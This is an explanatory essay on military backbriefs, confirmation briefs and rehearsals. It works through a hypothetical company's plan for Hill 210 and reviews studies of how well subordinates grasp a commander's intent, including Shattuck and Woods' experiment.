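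Someone with the right idea of an order may still not know what it requires later. The captain might sincerely say that she's there to stop the reserve, yet put her weapons where they can't reach the road. A question about fog tests one such decision, but she will make dozens more over the afternoon, and the lieutenant colonel can't judge those until she has a plan to show him.

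## The backbrief: presenting the plan before acting

By 17:00 the captain has a plan for Hill 210, and she goes back to the lieutenant colonel to present it. In her confirmation brief at noon, she told him what she thought he wanted. In the backbrief, she explains how her company will do it, while there is still time to change the plan or the order.

*Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* gives a commander three uses for a backbrief:

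- finding problems in his own concept of the operation
- finding problems in the subordinate's concept
- learning how the subordinate intends to accomplish the mission

A concept of the operation describes how the parts of a force will work together to accomplish the mission. The lieutenant colonel wrote his for three companies and may have given Hill 210 only a few minutes' thought. The captain has since spent five hours on it, so she is probably the first person to try seriously to make his order work on that ground, and she is well placed to find out if it can't work.

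The commander needs to hear his subordinate's plan even if neither of them has made a mistake. For example, he can't keep his artillery from firing on her soldiers unless he knows where they will be at 05:00.

### When and where to hold one

*Types of Rehearsals* places the backbrief after planning, whereas the 1998 newsletter spreads backbriefs across the planning process so that the commander can clarify his intent early. Both approaches have advantages. At 14:00 the captain could offer only a route and some rough times, but she could change them in a few minutes. At 17:00 she has much more for the lieutenant colonel to check, but changing it takes more work.

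A commander with enough time can hear the plan twice. *Training Execution Model*, from a U.S. Army manual for military police, lists eight training steps for a platoon, the first two of which are back briefs. The soldiers join in only later, when their leaders walk them through the plan.

The 1991 newsletter calls for the same people who heard the order to attend the backbrief, and it allows a battalion's operations officer to receive the backbrief instead of the commander. Ideally they meet somewhere overlooking the ground where they will fight. Another option is a critical spot, such as the boundary between two companies on the enemy's main approach, where each captain may be relying on the other to cover the same gap.

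But the 1998 newsletter warns, in its advice on rehearsals, that a group of commanders and their vehicles on a hillside may attract the enemy's attention. For backbriefs it recommends a large sketch map, which the lieutenant colonel can use almost anywhere, by day or night. The drawback is that he no longer sees the ground itself, so he may miss that a slope is steeper than it looks on paper.

### What the subordinate presents

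*Rehearsal Scripts* gives an example of what a battalion commander might tell his brigade commander about his plan. He is speaking at a combined arms rehearsal, where the units of a force go through the operation together. This rehearsal takes place after the backbrief, but he presents much the same information as he would in one.

His battalion has to pass through a breach, a gap that other troops have cleared in the enemy's obstacles, and attack the positions behind it. The right-hand column below shows why the brigade commander should listen to each part.

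| What the battalion commander describes | What the brigade commander can check |
|---|---|
| His task and purpose | Whether he still has them right after hours of planning |
| The conditions he needs before he moves, including an open breach and smoke in front of one enemy platoon | Whether he is relying on something that nobody has agreed to provide |
| His route, his formation and the order in which his companies pass through | Whether the battalion fits through the gap in time, and whether it gets in another unit's way |
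| The task and purpose of each company | Whether the companies' purposes add up to the battalion's purpose |
| Where each company aims, and when it shifts or stops its fire | Whether one company might shoot at another |
| What he will do if his assault company can't go on | Whether the plan survives its first serious failure |

The question about conditions is easy to neglect because a plan can be sound in itself and still depend on someone else's. This battalion commander assumes that another force will be firing on all three enemy platoons as he arrives. If that force's commander plans to be ready half an hour later, someone has to hear both plans to notice the conflict.

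The last row shows why a listener has to follow the details. The battalion commander says that if Company Charlie can't continue, he can bring up Alpha from a firing position. But earlier in the script he sent Bravo to that position to block the enemy's reserve, and put Alpha somewhere else. This is probably a slip in the newsletter. In a real brief, the brigade commander would need to ask which company the battalion commander meant, because moving Bravo may leave the enemy's reserve unblocked.

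The newsletter's battalion commander also explains how he will respond to sighting the enemy, coming under artillery fire, running into new obstacles, air attack, chemical weapons and radio jamming. Some of his answers are much better than others. He explains that every company will have a tank with a plough at the front to keep the breach open if there are new obstacles, but for jamming he says only that the battalion will follow its standard procedure.

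Plans for artillery need their own questions, and the same newsletter supplies a list for fire support rehearsals:

- What conditions or event will trigger the fire?
- Where is the target, and from where will someone observe it?
- Who is responsible for it, who is the backup, and which radio net will they use?
- What is the purpose of hitting it?
- What effect should the fire have?

An artillery officer can list targets neatly without having answered any of these questions except the location. Asking who will observe the target exposes a common gap, since the officer may have chosen a good target that nobody will be able to see. *Backbriefs* advises brigade and battalion commanders to have their subordinates include the fire plan when they brief, so a captain who describes only where her soldiers will go has left out part of her plan.

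### What can happen to the plan

In the simplest case, the commander looks for problems, finds none, and accepts the plan. His acceptance means less if he didn't look hard. It matters because people may not examine the same details again. According to the U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, a combined arms rehearsal generally doesn't repeat what a back brief has covered, except for where the forces are and what they consist of.

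He may instead find a fault in the plan and have the subordinate change it. If the captain had put her machine guns on the side of Hill 210 that faces away from the road, he would tell her that they couldn't stop anyone there, and she would move them.

The commander may also have to change his own order. *Rehearsal Scripts* assumes that subordinates will find issues in their commander's order while they plan, and calls for giving them time to resolve these before the rehearsal. They can resolve some issues themselves, but a captain, for example, can't change the battalion's timetable.

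Two sound plans may conflict. Company A plans to put a platoon beside the road on the far bank, and Company B plans to fire along that road. If both captains attend the backbriefs, one of them may notice the conflict. The lieutenant colonel then chooses a bend in the road as the limit of Company B's fire, and both captains mark it on their maps.

The commander first makes any of these changes aloud, so people who weren't there won't know about them. At the end of a supply rehearsal, *Rehearsal Scripts* has a recorder restate the changes and estimate when a written fragmentary order will follow. It would help to do the same after a backbrief.

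### The Hill 210 plan

The captain restated her mission correctly at noon, after the lieutenant colonel had put her right about the lookout post. At 17:00 she points to the map and says:

> We leave the assembly area at 03:00 and follow the track for six kilometres. Then we climb a kilometre and a half up the back of the hill, where they can't see us from the road. First Platoon clears the summit. Second and Third bring up the machine guns and cover the road, so the reserve can't get to Company A.

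This plan is much better than the one she would have made for a lookout post. She has the purpose right, her route is out of sight, and her weapons point at the road. A lieutenant colonel listening for the mistake she made at noon would be relieved and might accept the plan.

But she hasn't said when she will get there. He asks, and she says 06:00. When he asks how she worked that out, she says the company will walk at three kilometres an hour on the track, so it will turn off at 05:00, and she has allowed an hour for the climb. He then asks how fast soldiers can carry machine guns up that slope in the dark, and she says about a kilometre an hour. She had allowed an hour for the climb mainly because that was all the time she had left.

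With her own speeds, the times come out like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | Company B leaves the assembly area |
| 05:00 | It turns off the track after 6 km at 3 km/h |
| **06:00** | **Company A starts crossing the bridge** |
| 06:30 | Company B reaches the hill after 1.5 km at 1 km/h |
| 07:00 | Its machine guns are ready to cover the road |

Company B reaches the hill half an hour after the crossing begins, but it needs another half hour before its guns can fire on the road, which is what it is there to do. This assumes that it meets no enemy on the way up. If the lieutenant colonel had asked only when she would arrive, he would not have learned about the second half hour.

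Her confirmation brief couldn't have revealed this. At noon she said she would plan to be ready before 06:00, and she meant it, but she hadn't measured the route.

If the lieutenant colonel told her to leave earlier, he would contradict his own order, which forbids any company to leave its assembly area before 03:00 so that the enemy is less likely to notice the movement. His staff chose that time with Company A in mind, because that company is an hour's walk from the bridge. Company B needs three and a half hours to reach the hill and half an hour to set up its guns, so it would have to leave by 02:00 to be ready at 06:00. The captain therefore couldn't have met both requirements on this route at this pace, and the fault is mostly in the battalion's timetable.

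The captain suggests sending one platoon ahead with only its weapons and ammunition. It might manage four kilometres an hour on the track and one and a half on the slope. The walk would take two and a half hours and setting up another half hour. The guns would then be ready at exactly 06:00, so one wrong turn would make them late.

Moving the crossing to 07:30 would also solve the problem, but the lieutenant colonel may not be free to do that because the brigade is waiting to use the crossing.

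He decides to let Company B leave at 01:30, so its guns should be ready by 05:30. The enemy will have more time to notice the company, but he accepts that risk because the alternative is an unprotected crossing. He also has to warn everyone else, because a sentry who believes nobody will move before 03:00 may open fire on a column of soldiers at 01:45.

The captain has an hour of her planning time left, which is enough because her route and her platoons' tasks stay the same. But the change leaves her platoon leaders with seven and a half hours between her order at 18:00 and setting off, instead of the nine they expected. If she had given the lieutenant colonel a rough timetable at 14:00, she could have warned them three hours sooner. A captain who sees in the middle of the afternoon that her times don't add up should radio her commander rather than wait for a scheduled backbrief.

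### The time it takes

A captain with six hours to plan may resent spending part of them explaining her plan. Under the one-third rule, each level in turn keeps only a third of the time it receives. Suppose a battalion receives an order 24 hours before the operation starts:

| Level | Time available | Keeps for itself | Leaves to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 24 h | 8 h | 16 h |
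| Company | 16 h | 5 h 20 min | 10 h 40 min |
| Platoon | 10 h 40 min | 3 h 33 min | 7 h 7 min |

Even when everyone obeys the rule, the squads get only about seven of the 24 hours to rehearse, check their equipment and try to sleep. If the battalion takes 12 hours instead of eight, and the companies and platoons still keep only a third each, the squads are left with 5 hours and 20 minutes.

The time for the captains' backbriefs comes out of the companies' 5 hours and 20 minutes of planning time. If three captains each travel half an hour to headquarters, spend an hour there while all three present their plans, and travel half an hour back, each loses two hours, more than a third of that time. A captain who gives the same 20-minute brief by radio loses only 6 percent, but she doesn't hear the other two plans, so only the commander can notice if two companies plan to use the same track.

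Recent Army writing assumes much tighter timetables. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, argues that the Army's schools give junior leaders too little practice at planning quickly. Their short planning exercises last four to eight hours, whereas a leader in the field may have one or two, with too little sleep and an incomplete picture of the enemy. In his example, a mechanised infantry company must set off in three hours, so under the one-third rule its commander has one hour to complete his plan. Perez still wants leaders to follow the rule as far as they can, even when they have only a few hours.

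That commander cannot make the two-hour trip to headquarters. Perez suggests doing much of the work in training. A company can practise standard "plays", so that when its commander announces an advance with two platoons forward and one behind, the platoon leaders already know the outline of the plan and which three drills to rehearse. This should shorten a backbrief too. A captain who names a play that her battalion commander also knows can spend her few minutes on the times and places that differ from it. Perez warns leaders to use his timelines only when they have to, and not as a replacement for detailed planning and rehearsals when there is time.

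The commander could also save time by dividing up the backbriefs with his operations officer and senior sergeant. The 1998 newsletter suggests this approach for rehearsals, with the commander attending the one held by the main effort and sending the other two to the rest with the authority to adjust plans. For teams with almost no time, The Fivecoat Consulting Group suggests asking open questions of the people responsible for the critical parts. The lieutenant colonel could have found the fault in the Hill 210 plan by asking when the guns would be ready and how the captain knew.

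Commanders under pressure may hold no brief at all. Major (2013) writes in *Mission Command* that confirmation briefs are essential, but that commanders leave them out of training far too often because they lack time. Backbriefs take longer, so commanders are probably at least as tempted to skip them. Lack of time is a good reason not to call every captain to headquarters for a long meeting, but it doesn't justify skipping a five-minute radio call about a plan on which another company's lives depend.

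### When hearing a plan becomes dictating it

The Army tells commanders to set the result and let subordinates choose the method. In a backbrief, subordinates then explain their method to the commander before acting, which may leave them wondering how free they were to choose it.

Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it, and saw no contradiction in doing both. Whether the subordinate keeps her freedom depends mostly on how the commander responds to her plan. He can point out a problem, such as "Your guns won't be ready until 07:00", and let her look for a solution, but if he says "Put Second Platoon on the eastern slope", he has made the decision for her.

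In its 2014 staff manual, the U.S. Army gives similar advice to people who write orders. It suggests assigning a unit an axis of advance, which is a general path, instead of a direction of attack, which is a specific route the unit must follow. It also says that some phases need tighter control. When soldiers land by helicopter, the aircraft must arrive in a precise sequence, but the plan for what the soldiers do after landing may need less detail. For Hill 210, the lieutenant colonel should dictate where Company B must stop firing, since Company A's soldiers will be just beyond that point, but he has no comparable reason to choose which platoon carries the machine guns.

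The commander might ask himself whether his subordinate's plan would fail in its purpose or endanger someone else, or whether he would just have done it differently. If it's only a difference in approach, he should usually leave her plan alone, even if his own is slightly better, because she knows hers and would have to carry out an unfamiliar one in the dark.

The difference in rank makes this harder. Major estimates that battalion commanders have usually served for 16 to 18 years when they take command, while company-grade officers may have served for six to eight. Those extra ten years give a company commander good reason to want her battalion commander's opinion, but they also make it hard for her to reject. If he asks whether she has thought about the eastern slope, he may just be curious, but she may well move a platoon there. He can prevent this by saying plainly whether he is asking,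 suggesting or ordering.

Major compares the relationship between commander and subordinate to a checking account. Subordinates make deposits by accomplishing missions within the commander's guidance, which earns them more latitude to solve problems their own way. When the account is empty, the commander becomes more prescriptive. This is a reasonable way to decide how closely to question someone, but a new captain can make deposits only if her commander lets her carry out her own plans. If he replaces every plan she presents with his own, he never learns whether hers would have worked.

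Commanders can also do harm by giving too little guidance. Major argues that some subordinates then take initiative in the wrong direction, and others take none because they fear punishment. The captain is more likely to act boldly at 05:00 if she knows the lieutenant colonel has heard her plan and agrees with it.

Some people will dislike the process however well the leader handles it. The Fivecoat Consulting Group warns that a team may feel "micromanaged or belittled", and suggests that leaders get people used to the process by doing it themselves whenever a team member asks them for help. The firm is mostly describing restating a plan. Having to defend one's own plan to a superior seems even more likely to provoke those feelings.

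An accepted plan can also become too rigid. If the captain finds the track under water at 02:00, she should take another route, but she may hesitate because the lieutenant colonel approved the original. When he accepts the plan, he can make that less likely by telling her that she may change anything in it that no longer serves the purpose.

### Backbriefing in companies

The best-known argument for using backbriefs outside the armed forces is in *The Art of Action* (Bungay, 2010). Stephen Bungay, a management consultant and military historian, takes his model from the nineteenth-century Prussian Army. According to *Closing Implementation Gaps*, a review of the book in strategy+business, he starts from large organisations' inability to turn elegantly phrased plans into action. The symptoms he identifies include a "knowledge gap" between plans and outcomes, and an "alignment gap", in which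 people don't do what the plan intended.

In a podcast interview with Robinson and Gibson, Bungay says that writing more detailed plans often fails to close these gaps. Predictive plans and standard procedures work well for an organisation that does the same thing a thousand times, he argues, but they fail badly when there is uncertainty, friction or competition. He suggests instead that leaders brief people on the intent, hear back from them how they will achieve it, and review the results later. HRZone's review of the book lists briefing and backbriefing next to the freedom that Prussian commanders gave their officers in the field. Backbriefing lets a leader give people more freedom in how they act, because the leader has already heard what they intend to do.

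Suppose a chief executive asks the head of customer support to cut waiting times so that more customers renew their contracts. The head of support restates the order accurately, then returns a week later with a plan to end every call after five minutes. Waiting times would fall, but renewals would fall too, because many calls would end before the customer's problem was solved. The chief executive might also learn from the backbrief that the real obstacle is his own hiring freeze, and that he has to choose between the freeze and the target.

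A business usually has more time for a backbrief than a battalion at war, so lack of time is a weaker objection. But businesses rarely rehearse, so a mistake the backbrief misses may not be caught before the plan is carried out. It is also harder to decide when to hold the backbrief, because the head of support answers calls throughout and has no fixed deadline, such as 06:00, by which everything must be ready.

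Bungay draws on history and his own experience as a consultant and manager. These sources help explain how backbriefing should work, but they are weak evidence of how often it helps because they don't compare similar companies with and without it. Readers have found his argument persuasive, and his book was the Chartered Management Institute's Management Book of the Year for 2012. Some advisers have built backbriefing into their work. Bach, in *How to Move from Strategy to Action*, calls briefing and backbriefing key concepts in carrying out a strategy, but she works for CfL, a Danish organisation that advises companies on how to carry out their strategies.

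### When the brief becomes a formality

People who give many backbriefs get better at giving them, but their plans may not improve as quickly. For supply rehearsals, *Rehearsal Scripts* recommends a standard list of responses, and notes that units save significant time when everyone knows what to say and says it "without hesitation or prompting". This is sensible for reporting where the ammunition trucks will be, but a captain's fluent answer about a plan of attack may mean only that the captain has practised the answer. When the newsletter's battalion commander says he will deal with jamming by standard procedure, the brigade commander learns something only if he knows the procedure and believes the battalion has trained on it.

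A backbrief can also come too late to be useful. If the captain had issued her own order at 16:30 and then gone to see the lieutenant colonel, three platoon leaders would already have been working from her plan. Both officers would have known how much trouble a change would cause, which would have given them a reason not to add up the times.

Captains learn quickly whether their commander is really checking. If he has heard ten backbriefs and never changed a plan or his own order, he probably isn't asking hard questions, though it's possible that the plans and orders were all good. Captains who aren't asked hard questions have little reason to bring him their doubts, and they may start preparing for the presentation instead of the operation.

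Questions that the captain can't answer from her notes help prevent this. The lieutenant colonel could ask which of her times she is least sure of. If she is honest, she will say the climb, and they will find the problem even if he knows nothing about how fast soldiers walk uphill. He could also tell her which part of his order he is least sure of. She has to be willing to say that his 03:00 start won't work, which is easier if he has already admitted he might be wrong.

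## Which errors the briefs catch and which they miss

By 17:40 the lieutenant colonel has heard the captain restate her mission and present her plan. He has corrected her idea of what Hill 210 is for, and they have changed a timetable that would have put her guns in place an hour late. The attack can still go wrong in ways that neither conversation would have revealed.

The table below lists nine kinds of error and the checks that can expose them. Nobody seems to have measured how often each check succeeds, so the entries are inferred from what each check makes people say or do. "Yes" means that a careful listener could notice the error but might still miss it.

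| Error | Example from Hill 210 | Confirmation brief | Backbrief | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed task | The captain doesn't plan to stay until Company A is across | Specified tasks only | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong purpose | She thinks the hill is a lookout post | Yes | Yes, after hours of wasted planning | Yes, later still |
| A term understood differently | A platoon leader thinks "main effort" means the hardest fight | Rarely | Sometimes | Often, because people have to act on the term |
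| An infeasible plan | Her guns won't be ready until 07:00 | No | Yes, if someone checks the times | Yes |
| A clash between neighbours | Company B plans to fire where Company A plans to stand | Rarely | Yes, if someone hears both plans | Yes, if both companies take part |
| A fault in the order itself | Nobody may leave before 03:00 | Rarely | Yes | Yes, with little time left to fix it |
| An assumption both sides share | Everyone expects the reserve to use the road below the hill | No | Only if someone questions it | Only if someone plays the enemy freely |
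| A wrong choice once the plan breaks | The reserve does something unexpected and she responds badly | No | Only if the commander asks | Only if the rehearsal departs from the plan |
| A failure in execution | A platoon gets lost in the dark | No | No | Practice makes it less likely |

The only serious error the confirmation brief exposes well is a wrong purpose, and the backbrief can expose that too. The confirmation brief's advantage is that it comes before the planning. A commander who has time for only one should probably choose the backbrief, as long as he has the captain begin with her task and purpose.

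A confirmation brief is very unlikely to expose a fault in the order itself, because an accurate restatement repeats the fault. If the captain had said at noon that the start time was 03:00, the lieutenant colonel would have accepted her restatement as correct.

Two officers can also agree and both be wrong about the enemy. At noon the lieutenant colonel told the captain that the reserve would "probably" use the road below the hill. By 17:00 the captain was promising to cover "the road", and neither noticed that "probably" was missing. In both briefs he compares her beliefs with his own, so he won't notice a mistake they share. He would do better to ask the battalion's intelligence officer what might make the reserve choose another route.

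Neighbouring units' plans are more likely to clash when commanders leave the method to their subordinates. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his Israeli brigade commanders wide independence, and they failed to coordinate their movements. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later regretted the lack of strong control. If the commanders had heard each other's plans beforehand, one of them might have asked what the third brigade would do.

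Officers can attach different meanings even to the term "commander's intent". Coleman (1991), in *Comprehension or Confusion*, surveyed the U.S. Army's manuals of the time and found them inconsistent about the concept. He adopts the historian Martin van Creveld's idea that an army can decentralise command only if its officers think uniformly. If one officer had learned that the intent includes the method and another that it doesn't, both could say they had covered "the intent" and mean different things.

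All of these errors can also arise further down the chain of command, where the lieutenant colonel isn't there to hear them. The captain may brief him perfectly and then give her platoon leaders a muddled order. In *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*, Whitworth and Hone (2007) proposed that a commander read the orders written two and three levels below him and mark, on a line from "minimally" to "totally", how well they conveyed his intent. He would then answer eight to ten detailed questions on topics including urgency, locations and boundaries between units. They had not yet tried this in a real command setting. The lieutenant colonel has no time to read his platoon leaders' orders tonight, but he could do so in training.

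### What a rehearsal shows that talk doesn't

*Types of Rehearsals*, the 1991 newsletter, says backbriefs reveal problems in execution "to a lesser degree" than hands-on rehearsals. For this reason it expresses concern that 38 percent of task forces used backbriefs as their only rehearsal. It recommends that commanders hold backbriefs as often as possible, but combine them with a rehearsal in which people physically act out the plan. The figure indicates how common the habit was, but not whether those task forces fought worse than the others, because the newsletter doesn't compare their results.

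The two officers probably still missed something, because officers can discuss a climb at length without learning how long it takes. Under the revised plan, Company B's guns should be ready at 05:30, but only if the captain has guessed the speed of the climb correctly.

Suppose that after dark she has one squad carry a gun and its ammunition up 300 metres of similar ground behind the assembly area, and it takes them 24 minutes. At that speed, 750 metres an hour, the climb will take two hours instead of an hour and a half. The guns will be ready at 06:00, with none of her half-hour margin left. Even this is probably optimistic, since the squad was fresh and on the night it will already have walked six kilometres.

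She may also discover that the ammunition boxes rattle or that her radio doesn't work behind the hill. She wouldn't have mentioned these problems in a backbrief because she didn't know about them.

In a full-dress rehearsal, every member of the unit carries out their tasks along the expected timeline. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) says this gives the most detailed understanding of an operation. *Types of Rehearsals* advises units to build up to it, starting in good visibility on open ground and ending at full speed, with full loads, in terrain and light like those of the real operation. It also recommends that leaders rehearse by themselves first, so they don't waste their soldiers' time.

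Rehearsals take considerable resources. Armchair General, a military history outlet, lists time, people, ground, fuel, and wear on vehicles, and warns that some rehearsals are more likely than others to tip off the enemy. It also says that a badly executed rehearsal is worse than none, which seems too strong as a general rule, but a rehearsal in which everything goes smoothly could well leave a unit overconfident. For Company B, a full climb in the evening would exhaust people who have to do it again a few hours later, so the test with one squad is probably the better choice.

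The handbook describes terrain models, miniature versions of the ground, as historically the most common way to rehearse. People at a terrain model are mostly talking, as they would be in a backbrief, but the talk works differently. In the U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, Lieutenant Colonel Darrell Fawley describes how the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment rehearses a defence:

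1. The intelligence officer speaks as an enemy commander and moves a force across the model.
2. Whoever would see that force explains how they would spot it and on which channel they would report it.
3. The artillery officer names the target that the report triggers, and others explain what aircraft, obstacles or jamming would do.
4. The commander on that piece of ground explains how he would respond.
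5. The intelligence officer estimates the losses on both sides, and the next turn begins from there.

In a backbrief, the captain can say that she will call for artillery when the reserve appears. In a rehearsal on the terrain model, somebody has to see the reserve first, and if nobody has a view of that stretch of road, the gap becomes obvious. The regiment has a staff officer describe where all the friendly units start, because otherwise commanders go back to briefing their plans. Fawley reports that a detailed rehearsal can make up for many weaknesses in rushed planning. He commanded a squadron in the regiment, which holds more than 24 of these rehearsals a year, so he has seen many of them, but he doesn't compare operations with and without them.

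The intelligence officer can also expose a shared assumption by sending the reserve down the other road, but he has to be willing to spoil the plan. Observers at the Army's National Training Center found that rehearsals seldom allowed for losses, and that the imaginary enemy usually did what the unit wanted. A rehearsal like that gives the captain no practice in making difficult decisions.

### When the plan no longer fits: Shattuck's experiment

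Shattuck and Woods tested whether company commanders who had briefed their plans back would then do what their battalion commanders wanted (*Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, 2000). Lawrence Shattuck was an Army officer who taught at West Point, and David Woods, of Ohio State University, studied how people control complex systems.

They worked with four active-duty battalions: two of tanks, one of mechanised infantry and one of ground cavalry. In each battalion, the experiment went as follows:

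1. The battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order, which included his intent.
2. His four company commanders had another week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to him.
3. An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports. In one, something prevented the companies from completing their missions, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted overall. In the other, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next.
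4. The battalion commander explained how he expected his company commanders to respond to each report.
5. Each company commander read the same reports and reasoned aloud, on video, about what to do.
6. The battalion commander watched the videos and judged whether each response matched his intent. Former battalion commanders also watched them, as neutral observers.

The company commanders believed they were practising how to write orders, while the battalion commanders knew the subject was intent. According to the researchers, the battalion commander's written intent contained enough information to guide a response in both situations.

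Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, giving 32 responses. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these (53 percent) matched their intent. Shattuck and Woods then removed six of the 17, leaving 11 (34 percent of all responses). In three of the six, the company commander had stayed in place, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misinterpreted the information. In the other three, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had said he expected, but he accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

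The researchers were right to remove the coincidences, since an officer who does the right thing by misreading a report will probably do the wrong thing next time. Removing the three generous judgements is more debatable. The researchers argue that an intent should mark out a range of acceptable solutions instead of a single path, so a company commander who chose a different solution within that range followed the intent. Removing only the coincidences gives 14 of 32, or 44 percent, which is still less than half.

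#### Why the responses differed

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and to its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting. The others generally didn't mention the intent at all. They also went wrong in several more specific ways:

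- One commander decided to reposition his company when there wasn't time. The enemy would have attacked its flank as it moved.
- A few refused to act until they had more information.
- Some had information about the enemy but didn't take it into account.
- Some kept to their assigned missions even when a major event nearby threatened the aims of the whole force.
- Some disagreed with their battalion commander about what a military term meant.

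Shattuck's example of such a term is "delay". In U.S. Army usage, a force that delays an enemy gives up ground to slow it down. A company commander who thinks the word means holding the enemy in place for a while could repeat "delay the enemy at the ridge" perfectly in a confirmation brief. He could then present a plan with a strong position on the ridge, and his superior might not realise that he intended to stay there.

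Only some of these causes are failures to understand an order. The officer who misjudged his company's speed might have understood the intent perfectly, and better communication wouldn't have given him more time. So the result doesn't show that only 34 percent of subordinates understood their orders.

Earlier research on nuclear power plants by Woods and two colleagues found a similar pair of mistakes. Some operators kept following the rules after circumstances had changed, and others adapted without knowing enough to do it well. A commander who responds to the first mistake by urging his captains to use more initiative may therefore make the second more common.

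The battalion commanders were partly responsible too. Many of their intent statements included a very specific method, which didn't help once something blocked that method. Shattuck also describes a brigade commander whose long written intent set out a task for each of his units. When one of his battalion commanders asked him to clarify a mission, he replied in frustration that another task force wouldn't get through if the battalion failed. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably the clearer statement of intent. The captain needs to know something very similar about Hill 210.

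The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longest didn't match the intent noticeably more often. This is surprising, because officers often expect a subordinate to learn how the boss thinks. But with sixteen people, a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed. Shattuck still recommended that commanders explain the reasoning behind their decisions whenever they can, from their first day in command.

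#### How much the experiment can tell us about backbriefs

The most important limitation is that every company commander briefed his order back, so there is no comparison group to show how much this step helped. Without it, perhaps only 10 percent of responses would have matched, which would make the backbriefs very valuable, or perhaps the figure would still have been 34 percent.

The researchers also didn't measure how well each pair of officers agreed on the original plan. Some pairs may have disagreed from the start without noticing, rather than diverging only when the plan broke down. A more searching backbrief might have exposed the early disagreement.

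The sample was also small. If the 32 responses had been independent, 11 matches would be reasonably consistent with a true rate between about 20 and 52 percent. But each officer gave two responses and each battalion commander judged eight, so the responses weren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

Conditions were easier than in war in at least one way, because the company commanders had a week to write their orders and the captain has six hours. But officers in an exercise at their home base may have paid less attention than they would before a real attack. The experiment shows that a subordinate can brief a plan back to the commander and still choose something the commander doesn't want when the situation changes. How often this happens in real operations is unclear.

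### Asking "What would you do if...?"

Shattuck's remedy was to turn the experiment into training. The commander and his subordinates write their orders and brief them as usual. The executive officer, the second in command, then writes three to five situation reports in which the mission has become impossible, or has succeeded unexpectedly, while the intent still applies. The commander reasons aloud on video about what he would expect each subordinate to do, and the subordinates do the same for their own actions. The commander and each subordinate then watch the recordings together, and the executive officer helps them find where their reasoning differed.

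The commander needs to give his own answer before he hears the subordinate's, or he can easily persuade himself that he would have said much the same. The three generous judgements in the experiment suggest that he may be lenient even then, which is a good reason for someone else to compare the answers. Discussing the reasoning is also useful when the answers match, because that is how the researchers found the three coincidental matches.

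The lieutenant colonel has no video camera, but he can use the idea at the end of the captain's backbrief. He writes down an answer for himself and then asks her:

> It's 05:50 and your guns are ready. The enemy reserve has halted two kilometres short of the hill, out of your range. What do you do?

The commander has written "Stay on the hill, report, ask for artillery." His subordinate says she would take two platoons down and attack while the enemy is standing still. When he asks why, she replies, "You told me to stop the reserve, and I won't get a better chance."

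She has misunderstood the word "stop". She restated her mission correctly at noon, and her plan put the guns in the right place, because with the reserve on the road they belonged there whether she meant to block it or destroy it. The distinction matters now that the reserve has halted out of range. If her two platoons leave the hill, the reserve could drive past them and reach the bridge while Company A is crossing.

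He tells her that she has succeeded if the reserve is still two kilometres away when Company A reaches the far bank. He should then ask what she would do in another case, such as if half the reserve drove off and half stayed.

The question may also expose a weakness in his own thinking. If he can't write down an answer, or would accept two opposite ones, his intent doesn't settle the matter and he needs to decide what he wants. Her answer may also be better than his. She might point out that the artillery is already busy supporting the crossing, so his plan for the halted reserve wouldn't work either.

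Each question takes only a few minutes, but the commander can't ask about situations he hasn't thought of. If neither officer imagines that the reserve might take another road, neither will ask about it. The captain's calm answer at 17:45 is also weaker evidence than his decision at 05:50, when he will be cold, tired and perhaps under fire.

### Later tests of the method

The closest later test, reported in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014), involved 166 soldiers in 49 small teams. Each team's leader received a folding card that explained how to discuss an invented situation. The leader describes the situation, asks a "what if" question, listens to the subordinates' answers and reasons, and compares them with what he or she would want. In earlier interviews, the researchers had noticed that many commanders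 asked one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't fit their intent, so they used the card to instruct leaders to explore one question at a time.

The teams talked for 45 to 75 minutes about one tactical and one social situation. Afterwards, subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leader's significantly more closely than before, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

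These results are encouraging, but Orvis and colleagues had no control group. Any hour of conversation might have had the same effect, especially since the researchers had put some of the teams together at random that day. The participants also answered questionnaires and didn't have to act on a plan that had gone wrong. The results are stronger evidence that these discussions bring people's stated views closer together than that they improve decisions in battle.

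Another experiment tested what the commander should say in the original order. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) measured how closely subordinates' rankings of possible courses of action matched the commander's in a simulated law enforcement task. When missions changed unexpectedly, the rankings agreed more closely if the intent statement had given the values for setting priorities than if it had prescribed preferred actions. For Hill 210, the lieutenant colonel could say that Company A's crossing matters more than destroying the reserve or keeping the hill, which covers far more situations than "Use artillery if the reserve halts".

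Rankings also avoid having to call each answer a match or a mismatch. Suppose the lieutenant colonel ranks four responses to the halted reserve in this order:

1. Stay and call for artillery.
2. Stay and watch.
3. Send one platoon down.
4. Attack with most of the company.

Spearman's correlation, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. A captain who only swaps the first two responses scores 0.8, and one who moves the attack to first place and leaves the rest in order scores −0.2. A battalion commander could have used such scores to tell a slightly different answer from a completely different one.

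Results from a 2006 exercise by the United States and Singapore suggest that a commander who tried to save time by asking his subordinates how confident they are would gain little. In *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007) asked participants true-or-false questions about the situation and the commander's intent, such as whether sharing information with aid organisations fitted his wish to avoid civilian casualties. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer.

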